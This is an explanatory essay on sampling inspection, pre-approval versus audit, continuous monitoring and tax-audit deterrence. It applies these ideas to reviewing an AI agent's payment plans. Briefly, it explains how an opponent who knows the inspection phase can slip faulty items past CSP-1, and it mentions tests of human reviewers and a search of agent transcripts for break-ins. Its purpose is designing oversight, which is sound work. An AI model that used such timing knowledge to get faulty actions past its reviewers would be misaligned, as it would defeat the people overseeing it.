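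The table shows the best case for review, because it counts every fault that a reviewer looks at as a $50 loss avoided. If reviewers recognise only half the faults, a review saves half as much and the threshold rises to 4%. The threshold also rises to 4% if reviewers recognise every fault but read the plans only after execution, when the company can recover just half of each loss. The argument for checking all plans or none still holds in both cases, but the fault rate must be higher before checking them all pays.

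The company can also apply the rule separately to each type of plan. A wrong $30 refund costs at most about $30, so if a review costs $1, the company should review these refunds only if more than 3.3% are wrong. For a $5,000 payment that it could not get back, the threshold is 0.02%. The company can therefore follow the all-or-none rule by reviewing every large payment before it is made and no small refunds, even though it reviews only a small share of its plans overall.

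Deming thought managers should try to improve the numbers that go into such a calculation. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes 20 workers whose output was steadily about 2% defective. Their results varied no more than chance would explain, so blaming individual workers was useless. Only management could lower the rate, by changing something that affected all of them, such as the materials or the machines. In another case, a calculation gave the best workload as 60 items a day per inspector, which would have required more inspectors than the firm could easily find. The statistician proposed better supervision and changes to the physical conditions, and after a trial period the best workload had tripled. The company could likewise make its refund plans quicker to read, or correct the instructions that lead the agent to get 3% of them wrong. Either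 change might save more than moving from one column of the table to another.

### What a sample can tell the company

The main reply to Deming's argument is that a manager must know *p* to apply the all-or-none rule, and a company that has just installed an agent doesn't know it. The formula counts only the faults a sample removes, and leaves out what the company learns from the sample about the plans it hasn't read.

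That information can be worth far more than the removed faults. Suppose the company knows that its fault rate is either 1% or 3%, but not which. Staff read 500 plans, and the company decides to review everything if they find 10 or more faults. If the rate is 1%, they will find that many only about 3% of the time. If it is 3%, they will find fewer than 10 about 7% of the time. So one day's sample, which costs $500, will usually settle a choice worth $5,000 a day. This works only if the 500 plans are chosen at random.

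Once the company has its answer, repeating the same sample is worth much less, unless the rate can change. In a factory, it can change when suppliers change or machines wear out. At the company, the agent may get a new model, or a supplier may redesign its invoices. If the rate is normally 1%, a continuing 5% audit costs a net $250 a day (first row of the cost table). If the rate then rises to 3% unnoticed, the company loses $5,000 a day by not reviewing everything. Finding out one day sooner would save enough to pay for 20 days of the audit.

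The right sample size therefore depends on how often the fault rate changes and how quickly the company would otherwise find out. Sampling is more useful for faults that would go unnoticed than for ones that customers report.

### Changing the amount of checking as faults appear

Dodge published a method in 1943 that doesn't require anyone to know the defect rate in advance. It suits a production line, where items arrive one after another instead of in lots. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes this plan, known as CSP-1, and the many later versions of it. It works as follows:

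1. The inspector checks every item until *i* items in a row are good.
2. The inspector then checks only a random fraction *f* of the items.
3. As soon as one of these is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

To find how much checking this takes, Dodge worked out the average length of each phase. The phase of full checking lasts [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ]/[*p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ] items on average, and the sampling phase lasts 1/(*fp*). Dividing the items checked in both phases by all the items that go past gives the average fraction inspected:

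*F* = *f*/[*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁱ].

With *i* = 100, *f* = 5% and 2% of plans faulty, for example, full checking lasts for 327 plans on average and sampling for the next 1,000, of which the reviewer reads 50. That is 377 plans out of 1,327, or 28%. If the company held every plan it was about to check and stopped every fault it found, its 10,000 daily plans would turn out like this:

| Faulty plans | Share checked | Plans read per day | Faulty plans that still run |
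|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.5% | 550 | 9 |
| 1% | 13% | 1,260 | 87 |
| 2% | 28% | 2,840 | 143 |
| 5% | 90% | 8,990 | 51 |

The sampling plan comes close to Deming's rule without anyone calculating *p*. It checks little when faults are rare and nearly everything when they are common. Fewer faulty plans get through at a fault rate of 5% than at 2%, because at 5% the reviewers rarely see 100 good plans in a row. If the fault rate is steady, at most about 1.5% of the plans that run are faulty, which happens at a fault rate of about 2.5%. Quality engineers call this maximum the *average outgoing quality limit*.

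The average workload doesn't show how much staffing needs vary. Reading 550 plans takes about 18 hours, and reading 8,990 takes about 300. The company would have to keep about 35 more reviewers available for bad days, or delay the agent's work until its few reviewers caught up. Returning to full checking after a single fault also makes the workload fluctuate. Hryniewicz calls this the weakest point of CSP-1. In 1951, Dodge and Mary Torrey proposed a version that returns to full checking only if a second defect appears soon after the first, but it responds less well to a sudden decline in quality.

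CSP-1 is also fairly slow to react to a sudden rise in faults. If an update to the agent raises its fault rate to 5% overnight while reviewers are reading one plan in twenty, the agent will produce about 1,200 plans before the reviewers have a 95% chance of seeing a fault. At the company's volume, that takes less than three hours. But about 60 of those plans will be faulty, the same number as with the one-in-10,000 fault, and nearly all of the faulty plans will have run.

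### Where the calculations stop holding

Dodge derived the formula for a process in *statistical control*. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. An AI agent's faults are unlikely to be independent, because an agent that misreads one invoice from a supplier will probably misread the rest. CSP-1 can still handle dependent faults. If 300 faulty plans arrive in a row, the sample will probably include one of the first few dozen, and full checking can then stop the rest. CSP-1 does worse if faults tend to occur during the sampling phase and disappear during full checking.

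Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that CSP-1 still guarantees a limit on outgoing defects when the production process is not in statistical control. Hryniewicz gives this limit as (1 − *f*)/(1 + *if*), which is 15.8% with the settings used above, compared with 1.5% under statistical control.

An opponent who knows which phase the inspector is in can produce this result by sending 100 good items during full checking and then only bad ones. With one item in twenty checked, the inspector takes 20 bad items on average to find one, so 19 get through. Each cycle therefore lets through 19 bad items in 120, or 15.8%. Hryniewicz reports that critics find the limit too pessimistic, since it takes an all-knowing "evil demon" to reach it. Defects from a worn machine don't follow such a strategy, but a supplier who learns the inspection schedule might use one, and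 nuclear inspectors have to expect it.

The calculations also depend on how reliably inspectors spot defects. Dodge and Romig assume that inspection never overlooks one. In CSP-1, a missed fault gets through and also counts as one of the 100 good items that allow full checking to stop. If 2% of the company's plans are faulty but reviewers recognise only half of the faulty plans they read, they read 13% of all plans, as they would if the fault rate were 1%, instead of 28%. About 187 faulty plans a day then run instead of 143. ASTM, which publishes industrial standards, addresses this risk in its continuous sampling standard with "checking inspection", in which the supplier reinspects a sample of fully checked items to test the people who checked them. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, which most testers approved, was a similar test.

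All of these methods control averages, so they work best when no single item can do much harm. Dodge and Romig therefore exclude some checks from their tables. They say a characteristic may not be suitable for sampling if it is vital to how the product works and the factory can inspect every item for it.

In principle, Deming's rule can handle a very large loss, since a larger *k*₂ lowers the threshold, but it is hard to show that the fault rate is below that threshold. If a review costs $1 and one kind of faulty plan would cost $1 million, the company can skip the review only if fewer than one plan in a million has that fault. By the rule of three, it would need about 3 million clean audits to support that claim. At 500 audits a day, this would take more than 16 years, and the agent would have to stay the same throughout.

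## Approving payments, auditing them and monitoring them continuously

Governments, like factories, have had to decide how much to check and when. The US government and the European Commission both used to have a central office check payments before they were made, and both stopped.

### Why the US stopped checking vouchers centrally

The US Congress created the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) in 1921 to audit federal departments' spending independently. At first its clerks mostly examined *vouchers*, the papers that support a payment, after the money had been paid. *GAO History 1921-1991* (Trask, 1991) reports that GAO began pre-auditing payments, or checking them before they were made, on 1 March 1927. GAO's first head, John Raymond McCarl, argued that this let the government keep its money until someone had checked the claim. Recovering a wrong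 payment afterward took time and money, caused payees hardship and sometimes failed. In 1930 GAO pre-audited 721,561 vouchers and found 97% of them correct, which left over 21,000 to question before payment.

The work needed a lot of people, and GAO's staff grew from about 1,950 in 1933 to nearly 5,000 by mid-1938. In 1934 GAO opened its first field office, in Lexington, Kentucky, just to pre-audit payments to tobacco farmers. A committee that President Roosevelt set up in 1936 objected to GAO's mixture of duties. GAO prescribed the departments' accounting systems and made final rulings on how they could use their money, so its head was "auditing his own accounting". The committee thought the government had no truly independent and prompt audit.

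During the Second World War, GAO received vouchers faster than it could audit them. It received 26 million in 1943 and 61 million in 1944, and ended the war with a backlog of about 35 million, although its staff reached almost 15,000 in 1946. Examiners who had lost their jobs told Congress that many transport vouchers were stamped "audited" when nobody had really examined them. After public hearings, GAO had to audit the freight payments again, and it found millions of dollars in overcharges, mostly by railroads. Full review now took place after payment, but the volume was still unmanageable.

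GAO found an alternative in its audits of government-owned corporations, which it greatly expanded from 1945. Auditors examined questionable items, sampled the rest, and studied each corporation's own financial controls. In 1949 GAO announced that it would audit ordinary agencies in a similar way. The Budget and Accounting Procedures Act of 1950 made the executive branch responsible for accounting systems and directed GAO to consider how good an agency's internal controls were when deciding how many vouchers to check. According to GAO's *Always Do Right* (1980), the act was meant to make federal programme managers take responsibility for controlling the money. GAO handed voucher checking to the executive branch and reviewed agencies' controls instead. When its new headquarters opened in 1951, GAO no longer needed the building's open floors for hundreds of clerks or its windowless rooms for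 storing vouchers.

### The European Commission's visa

The European Commission kept central approval for another half century. The official responsible for an item of spending, the *authorising officer*, had to get a *visa*, or approval, from the Commission's Financial Controller. In 2002, officers still submitted about 350,000 operations for a visa (European Commission, 2006).

The controller's staff examined only 10% of operations, according to Agence Europe's *Commission examines report for 1999* (2000). They found errors in 1.8% of proposed commitments and 0.7% of payment orders, and after corrections they annulled only 0.5% and 0.3%. Officers therefore had to wait for a visa before proceeding, even though most files got no closer look than they would have in a sampled audit.

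In 1999 the whole Commission resigned over allegations of fraud and mismanagement. The Committee of Independent Experts, which investigated the allegations, recommended giving authorising officers more responsibility. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)461* (2000) proposed that officers answer for their own spending under the supervision of an internal audit service, and that in return the Commission drop central controls, including the visa.

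The reasoning was that central approval weakened the spender's own sense of responsibility. An officer who knows that a controller must sign may check less carefully, and can point to the signature if the payment turns out to be wrong. The controller knows less about the project and has to rely on the officer's papers. This is plausible, and the 1977 Lima Declaration contained a similar warning, but the Commission didn't test the claim. The low rate of annulments could mean that officers were careful or that the controller missed many errors.

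The reform didn't end approval in advance either. Agence Europe's *In 2000 one sixth of transactions presented to financial control were examined* reports that the Commission moved more than half of the controller's 221 posts to other departments and planned for each spending department to run its own prior checks. In Brussels, as in Washington, the people closest to the spending took over checking individual payments, and auditors concentrated on whether those checks worked.

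### How a financial auditor samples today

An auditor of a company's accounts tries to judge whether the accounts as a whole are wrong by enough to matter to someone who relies on them, not to find every wrong payment. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US regulator that oversees auditors of listed companies, allows some uncertainty when examining everything would cost too much relative to the harm from a wrong conclusion. If the harm would be too great, the auditor has to examine everything.

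The auditor first sets a *tolerable misstatement*, the largest error in an account that would still leave the financial statements acceptable. The auditor then takes a sample and projects its errors onto the whole account. In the standard's example, an auditor reads every twentieth item, 50 out of 1,000, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Multiplying by 20 gives a projected overstatement of $60,000, which exceeds a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. A projection of $10,000 would usually be reassuring, but one of $45,000 would not, because the true figure could easily be above $50,000.

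Under the standard, auditors individually examine any payment that could be wrong by more than the tolerable misstatement and sample only the rest. They would learn little from a sample that happened to miss such a payment. Dodge and Romig made a similar exception for vital parts, but here the reason is the amount of money.

A common method, *monetary-unit sampling*, builds this into the selection by choosing dollars instead of payments. Suppose a company has recorded $1 million of payments, the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, and the auditor expects no errors and accepts a 5% risk of missing a misstatement that large. By the rule of three, the auditor needs to select about 60 dollars, or one in every 16,667. The auditor picks a random starting point, takes every 16,667th dollar after it, and examines the whole payment containing each chosen dollar. A $20,000 payment is certain to be included,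 while a $100 payment has a 0.6% chance.

This works well for overpayments but badly for underpayments. If a clerk records a $3,000 debt as $30, the entry has almost no chance of being selected. An unrecorded payment cannot be selected, however large the sample. *AS 2315* tells auditors to use other records to find omissions, for instance by checking later cash payments for purchases missing from the accounts. Anthropic's first search for break-ins had the same weakness, since it could not find any in the transcripts it left out.

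The standard also warns that even an auditor who examines every item can fail to recognise an error in a document.

### Less prior approval in Pakistan

None of this shows whether approval in advance is worthwhile. Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested this with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, whose offices buy goods such as printing paper and cleaning products. After a vendor delivers, the office's procurement officer takes the paperwork to the Accountant General, a separate federal agency with an office in each district. The Accountant General either approves the payment or asks for more documents while the vendor waits. This pre-audit happens after the purchase, so it can hold back payment but can't prevent a poor deal.

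The researchers randomly assigned 688 offices to four groups, and 587 took part:

- The control group carried on as before.
- The autonomy group got 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) to spend without pre-audit, roughly a tenth of an average budget. For other purchases, the finance department issued a checklist of the documents that the Accountant General could lawfully demand.
- The incentive group could earn bonuses of between half a month's and two months' salary for getting good value.
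- The last group got both autonomy and bonuses.

Officers entered detailed descriptions of what they bought, so the researchers could compare prices for nearly identical goods across about 21,000 purchases. Autonomy lowered prices by 8–9%, with no visible change in what offices bought or how much. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3%, too small an effect to distinguish from zero.

Slow approval seems to explain much of the difference. The researchers measured the share of purchases that each district's Accountant General had approved in the last month of the financial year. A high share was a sign that the office had been delaying approvals. Autonomy lowered prices by about 13% where the share was above 22%, and had no clear effect at or below that level. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

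Vendors presumably charge more when they expect to wait for payment, but that can't be the whole explanation, because it would imply interest of 242% a year. Officers with autonomy also spent 16% more time on procurement and cared less about finding vendors who could offer credit or help with approvals. The pre-audit had given officers odd priorities. More of them said that incomplete paperwork would seriously harm their careers than said overpaying would.

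Bandiera and colleagues use a simple model to explain when a second official helps. Officers and monitors can each be good or bad, and "bad" means either corrupt or just lazy. The researchers chose the prices below to illustrate the model, and they are not estimates from Punjab.

| | No pre-audit | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good officer** | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| **Bad officer** | 123 | 113 | 138 |

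If half the officers are bad, the average price without pre-audit is 111.5. With pre-audit, it is 106.5 if every monitor is good and 136.5 if every monitor is bad. On these numbers, pre-audit lowers the average price only if fewer than one in six monitors is bad. A monitor who can block a payment can also demand a bribe for approving it, so adding such a monitor is risky unless monitors are clearly more honest or efficient than the people they check.

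The researchers found no sign that a few officers badly abused their autonomy while the average improved, which is one fear about granting it. If anything, the highest prices fell too.

All four groups still faced an audit after the year ended. The experiment therefore measures the effect of loosening the prior check while keeping the later one. It doesn't compare approval with audit, and it can't separate the effect of the cash from that of the checklist. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the study, suggests combining greater autonomy with rigorous post-audit, but the experiment in Punjab didn't make the post-audit more rigorous.

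### More audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, varied the amount of auditing. The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme, typically about $8,800 per village. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. In 283 randomly chosen villages, officials learned after receiving the award but before building began that auditors would certainly come, and that they would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

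To measure theft, Olken estimated what each road had actually cost. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to find out how much material is lost when nobody steals any. The missing money was the gap between the road's estimated cost and what the village reported spending.

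In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the money for the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit with certainty. Other analyses give a smaller reduction for the roads alone, as low as 4.8 percentage points, but about 9 points when Olken includes related works such as culverts and retaining walls.

Most of this was deterrence, with officials stealing less because they expected an audit rather than because auditors had made them return the money. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already had a first audit during construction did no better than those still waiting for one.

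Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when officials knew that an audit was coming. One likely reason is that an audit did not guarantee a penalty. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mainly procedural, such as an incomplete expenditure ledger (50%) or improper tendering (38%). The auditors rarely had proof of theft that would stand up in court. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report. More project jobs also went to officials' relatives, which suggests that some officials switched to a benefit that the auditors didn't check.

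Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. A lower audit rate might be better value, because the cost rises in proportion to the number of audits, while a rate of 25% or 50% might provide much of the deterrence. But Olken compared only rates of 4% and 100%, so this is a guess. The effect might fade if auditors returned every year and villages learned how to bribe them.

This experiment varied the chance of an audit but not the timing, apart from the first audits during construction. It gives good evidence that people who expect an audit behave better, but it doesn't show whether approval in advance would have done more. The villages did have a form of staged approval, because the programme paid them in three instalments and a village meeting had to accept the accounts for one instalment before the next arrived. More than a quarter of the money still went missing in the control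 villages, perhaps because those meetings usually drew only 30 to 50 people, most of them from the village elite.

### Testing every payment as it happens

An annual audit may examine a payment many months after it was made. Vasarhelyi and Halper described a faster method, *continuous auditing*, in a 1991 paper on work at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Their software collected figures from the telephone company's billing system as it produced them, compared them with expected values, and raised an alarm when the difference was too large. Auditors wrote the tests once and then spent their time on the exceptions.

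Banks now run similar tests on individual transactions. A program might compare each payment with the customer's usual amounts and look for new payees or several transfers in quick succession. If a payment looks suspicious, the bank can let it through and alert an investigator, which is an audit with a very short detection delay. Or it can hold the payment until someone checks it, which is approval in advance for a small share of payments.

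Suppose that 10 of the company's 10,000 daily plans each pay an invoice twice. An automatic test flags nine of them, along with 1% of the sound plans. Staff get about 109 alarms, 100 of them false, and can read them all in under four hours. A random audit of 500 plans takes 17 hours and includes an average of 0.5 duplicate payments. But if only one plan a day is faulty, at least 99% of the alarms are false, and staff may stop reading them carefully. Holding the flagged payments would delay about 100 good ones a day. The company would still need the random audit, since the test detects only duplicates.

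Continuous testing also raises the problem of independence that troubled GAO's critics in the 1930s. An auditor who designs the tests and decides which payments to release is running part of the company's controls, so can't give an independent opinion on them. US law bars external auditors from designing their clients' financial information systems. To avoid the problem, the company usually runs the monitoring and the auditor tests whether it works. Auditors can still use software to analyse large numbers of transactions for their own purposes, and the PCAOB (2024) found that some were doing more of this. It tightened its rules because an auditor could run such an analysis and still not have enough evidence for an opinion.

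Instant payments leave very little time to check a payment after it is sent. Under an EU regulation adopted in 2024, the money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour. A bank that discovers a fraud an hour later can ask for the money back, but the fraudster may already have moved it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check before a transfer whether the recipient's name matches the account, and warn the payer if it doesn't.

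The same regulation takes the opposite approach to sanctions. Banks used to screen individual instant payments against lists of sanctioned people, which blocked many legitimate payments. They must now check their own customers against the EU's lists at least once a day instead, and let the payments through. Banks can do this check in advance because they already know their customers' names, but a fraud may not exist until someone makes the payment.

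A person's approval also gives little protection against a fraudster who has deceived that person. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, reported in 2025 that customers had lost about £450 million in 2024 to scams in which they authorised the payment themselves. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank slows a few payments so that it can check them while it still has the money.

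## Why rare tax audits deter some evasion and not other evasion

Village officials in Olken's experiment stole less when they knew an audit was coming, but taxpayers know they probably won't be audited. About a third of UK taxpayers, including the self-employed, landlords and company directors, have to report their own income on a tax return. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) reports that between 1998 and 2009 these people had on average a 2.8% chance of a targeted audit, which HMRC (the UK tax authority) opens because it suspects a problem, and a 0.04% chance of a random one. Yet only about 6.5% of the tax owed in the UK goes uncollected.

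### When evasion ought to pay

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice people make when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. In this account, offenders have the same basic motives as other people but different costs and benefits. Allingham and Sandmo (1972), in *Income tax evasion*, applied this idea to a taxpayer deciding how much income to declare.

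In the simplest version, the taxpayer is *risk-neutral*, meaning that only the average outcome matters. Suppose the taxpayer evades $1 of tax and the authority detects this with probability *p*. The taxpayer must then pay the dollar plus a penalty, which is a fraction *s* of the evaded tax. Evasion gains $1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses *s* dollars with probability *p*, so the expected gain is

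(1 − *p*) − *ps* = 1 − *p*(1 + *s*).

Evasion loses money on average once the chance of detection, *p*, exceeds 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the penalty as a share of the evaded tax. With a penalty of 20%, the usual US rate for careless or substantial underpayment, that threshold is 83%. With a penalty of 100%, the UK maximum, it is 50%. A 2.8% chance of detection would be enough only if the penalty were almost 35 times the evaded tax. Few people could pay that, and it would ruin some who had made honest mistakes.

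The threshold applies to the probability of detection, which is lower than the probability of an audit because auditors miss some evasion. If they recognised only half of the evasion they examined, evasion would still be profitable under a 20% penalty, even if they audited everyone.

### Income that somebody else reports

Employers report wages to the tax authority, and banks report interest. A computer can compare those reports with the tax return, so someone who leaves out a salary is almost certain to be caught, however few audits there are. Nobody reports the cash a customer pays a builder, so this check can't detect a builder who leaves it out.

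*Cheating Ourselves* (Slemrod, 2007) cites US figures for 2001 in which taxpayers misreported a smaller share of income when the tax authority had more outside information about it. They misreported 53.9% of income where the authority had little or no such information, 8.5% where it had some, and 4.5% where it had a lot. The figure fell to 1.2% where the payer also withheld the tax.

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment with over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. Before the next year's returns were final, it sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

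People who had been audited reported more income the following year than people who hadn't, but only income that no third party reported to the tax authority. Letters threatening an audit had the same pattern of effects, and the threat of a certain audit had a larger effect than the threat of a 50% chance of one. Income that third parties reported was already almost entirely correct.

Advani and colleagues set the Danish audit results beside their own from the UK:

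| Type of income | Share of income not reported, Denmark | Share of income not reported, UK | People under-reporting it, Denmark | People under-reporting it, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employment | 14.9% | 26.1% | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Dividends | 2.3% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Employment | 1.1% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 28.5% |

The UK figures cover only people who have to file a return, so they don't describe ordinary employees. More than a quarter of these filers with a salary under-reported it, though usually not by much. In the UK, outside information seems to limit how much income people leave out more than whether they leave any out.

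Later versions of the deterrence model allow for this by letting the chance of detection rise with the amount evaded. If each $1,000 of evaded tax adds 5 percentage points to the chance of detection, and the penalty is 20%, a risk-neutral taxpayer does best by evading about $8,300, although the chance of detection is then only 42%. Evading more would increase the risk to everything already hidden. If the taxpayer also has a salary, the chance of detection jumps once they leave out any of it, so a sensible evader hides some of the cash income and declares the whole salary.

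### People who pay when they could evade

Auditors found no under-reporting of self-employment income by about 41% of the UK filers who had such income, and outside reports can't explain why. Some of these filers had probably hidden income that the auditors missed. Economists have suggested that the rest complied because they disliked risk, had mistaken beliefs about audits, or were honest.

Dislike of risk alone is unlikely to explain why rare audits deter evasion. Someone who evades $1,000 in tax, with a 2.8% chance of detection and a 20% penalty, will probably gain $1,000 but might lose $200. To be deterred by risk alone, they would have to mind losing a dollar about 174 times as much as they value gaining one. An audit also takes time and causes worry, and US law allows prison for wilful evasion, so the true stakes are higher than the penalty, but they would have to be much higher to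 explain the deterrence.

People may also think audits are more common than they are. This probably explains only part of the deterrence, because the warnings in the Danish letters would have had no effect on people who already expected an audit.

Taxpayers' honesty is hard to measure because auditors can't reliably tell a lie from a mistake. Among Americans who reported incomes between $50,000 and $100,000 in 1988, 60% paid too little, 26% paid the right amount and 14% paid too much, according to the figures Slemrod cites. The people who paid too much were presumably not trying to cheat, so some of those who paid too little had probably made mistakes as well. The threat of a penalty can make people more careful, but they can't learn from it which rule they have misunderstood.

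### How an audit affects later tax returns

Audits might increase evasion if people who have just been audited think they are safe for a while. Researchers call this the *bomb-crater effect*, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to hit the same place. Some laboratory experiments with students found it. Advani and colleagues looked for it among real taxpayers, using more than 53,000 returns that HMRC had selected at random.

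Advani and colleagues found that the average HMRC audit brought in about £830 directly, and that over the next five years audited people paid an average of about £1,230 more tax than similar people whom HMRC had not selected. In the version of their paper published in 2023, they attribute 60–65% of the revenue from audits to changes in what people reported after the audit.

An audit might deter later evasion by convincing people that penalties are heavier than they thought or that HMRC is now watching them. It might also give HMRC information that makes later evasion easier to detect. Once HMRC knows the size of someone's pension, it will notice if the pension disappears from the next return. But a self-employed person's income varies from year to year, so an old audit soon becomes little help in checking it.

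The results fit the second explanation better. The effect on reported pension income was still at 80% of its peak after six years, while the effects on self-employment income and dividends had almost disappeared after three years. If taxpayers had just felt watched, the effects should have faded at similar rates. Only people whose returns had errors changed what they reported, whether or not they received a penalty. The estimates for separate types of income are imprecise, though. When the researchers compared two types of income for the same people, the effect faded faster for the less stable type in eight out of ten pairs. A result at least that strong would happen by chance about 5.5% of the time.

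An audit seems to work partly by turning unverified income into income that the tax authority can check. This can help the authority decide when to audit someone again. Advani and colleagues suggest re-auditing people with self-employment income or dividends after about four years, and people with pensions later.

Audits in the US also raise later tax payments, mostly on income that nobody else reports. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, an Italian study, cites US results in which audits raised reported wages by 0.4% over three years and self-employment income by 7.5%.

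In-person tax audits are expensive. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) put their average cost at $6,418, compared with $564 for an audit by letter. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate that each dollar spent on in-person audits in the US brought in $2.17 at first. The return was only $0.96 for audits of people in the bottom half of incomes, but $6.29 for the top 0.1%.

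Over the 14 years after an audit, audited people paid additional tax worth 3.2 times what the audit itself had recovered. Counting these later payments, an extra dollar spent on audits yields about $5 from people below the median income and more than $12 from those above the 90th percentile. The researchers measured later payments after random audits and assumed that the result also applies to ordinary audits, most of which are targeted. People whom the authority already suspects may respond differently.

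Neither the British nor the American estimates include the effect on people who were never audited. The Danish letters come closer to measuring that effect, but they told people that an audit was likely or certain, so they don't show how much evasion an ordinary, unannounced 2.8% chance of an audit prevents.

### Why some audits stay random

Random audits usually find less unpaid tax than targeted ones, and they trouble more innocent people. More than half of the returns in the UK programme were correct. Of the people who had underpaid, 4% owed more than £10,000 each and together accounted for over 42% of the unpaid tax. If an authority could identify those people in advance, it would have little reason to audit the others.

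A tax authority needs random audits to learn how to recognise likely evaders. If plumbers start taking more cash and the selection rules ignore plumbers, targeted audits will rarely detect the problem, and plumbers will keep looking honest in the audit records. HMRC uses random audits to estimate total evasion and find out what predicts it. It also wants everyone who files a return to face some chance of an audit.

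The US tax authority, the IRS, ran random audits for tax years from 1963 to 1988, mainly to improve its targeting. According to Slemrod, it cancelled the programme in 1995, partly to save money. Members of Congress had complained that it was unfair to put people through a detailed audit for research, and some IRS staff wanted the auditors to work on more productive cases. For years afterward, the IRS estimated unpaid tax by assuming that misreporting rates had not changed since 1988.

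The IRS started again with about 46,000 returns for 2001, using a less burdensome method. Experienced auditors first compared each return with what employers, banks and others had reported. They then accepted some returns without contacting the taxpayer, sent other taxpayers letters asking about up to three items, and met the rest in person. The IRS also oversampled sole proprietors, who made up 46% of the sample but only about 6% of taxpayers. Because it knew how much it had oversampled them, it could correct for this when estimating the national total.

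Random selection helps only if auditors do the audits. In the UK, local teams never opened about a third of the selected cases, largely because they were too busy. If the taxpayers in those cases underpaid as often as the audited ones, about 12% of all UK taxpayers underpay. If none of them underpaid, the figure is 8%. Advani and colleagues can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, and even the higher one assumes that auditors caught every underpayment.

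### Clearing an invoice before it counts

Late audits are less of a problem for income tax than for many other things, because the authority can usually still collect the money with interest. Random audits of UK returns ended an average of 14.3 months after filing. Value added tax (VAT) is more vulnerable to delay. A business charges VAT to its customers, subtracts the VAT it has paid to its suppliers, and sends the difference to the state. In *missing trader fraud*, a company charges VAT, keeps it and disappears. The customer still claims the deduction, and an auditor who arrives a year later can't collect the tax from the missing company.

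Some countries therefore check invoices before they become valid, a system known as *clearance*. Italy has required it for most sales since 2019. The seller sends an electronic invoice to a platform run by the tax authority, which checks details such as the format, tax numbers and arithmetic. If the invoice passes, the platform delivers it to the customer. If it fails, the law treats it as never issued, and the seller has to correct and resubmit it. Hungary checks invoices afterward. The seller's software sends the data to the authority as soon as the invoice exists, but the invoice is valid without the authority's approval.

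Clearance can stop an invoice with a false tax number, but it can't confirm that the sale took place. In Mexico, the tax authority or a company it has authorised must certify every electronic invoice. Even so, the authority said in 2019 that more than 8,000 companies had issued almost nine million invoices for transactions that never happened. The buyers had used these invoices to claim deductions. Clearance also can't catch a cash sale for which nobody writes an invoice.

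The best evidence on revenue comes from Peru, which made electronic invoices compulsory for different groups of firms at different times. In *Digitalization to Improve Tax Compliance*, Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues (2022) used this to compare firms and found that reported sales and purchases rose by over 5% in the first year, mainly among small firms and in industries with a lot of evasion. Italy estimated that its own system brought in about €2 billion of extra VAT in 2019, but the estimate had no comparison group, and other things that affect VAT also changed.

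Neither result shows that approval in advance was responsible, because electronic invoices also give the authority a record of every sale from both the seller's and the buyer's side, as an employer's report does for wages. A system like Hungary's supplies the same information without making anyone wait for approval. Clearance might help further against fraudsters who disappear quickly, but a comparison with paper invoices can't separate the effect of clearance from the effect of the extra information.

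A clearance system also puts a single piece of software between every seller and every customer. Poland planned to make its system compulsory in July 2024 but postponed it to February 2026 after finding serious faults. Its rules let sellers issue invoices offline and upload them by the next working day, so those invoices are checked only after they are issued. Businesses also have to pay for compatible software, and the tax authority holds detailed records of what everyone buys. Italy kept doctors' bills to patients out of its system for privacy reasons.

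The European Union will require businesses to report certain sales to tax authorities, but it does not require the authorities to clear the invoices first. Under rules adopted in March 2025, businesses that sell to businesses in other member states must issue electronic invoices from July 2030, generally within ten days of the sale, and send the data to the tax authority at the same time. Member states can already require electronic invoices for domestic sales without the special permission that Italy once needed. Countries with older domestic reporting systems have until 2035 to make them comply with the EU rules. In 2022, before the final text existed, the European Commission predicted that the reporting rules would reduce VAT fraud by up to €11 billion a year.

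### Who has a reason to change

The threat of an audit deters people only if they expect to be caught, care about the penalty and can still change course. A builder who takes cash can easily declare more of it but has little reason to expect to be caught. The owner of a shell company that sells false invoices may expect the tax authority to find it and not care, because the penalty falls on a company with no money. Becker's calculation still applies to that owner, but a larger fine on the company won't change the result. The authority would have to penalize the owner personally or make the invoices unusable.

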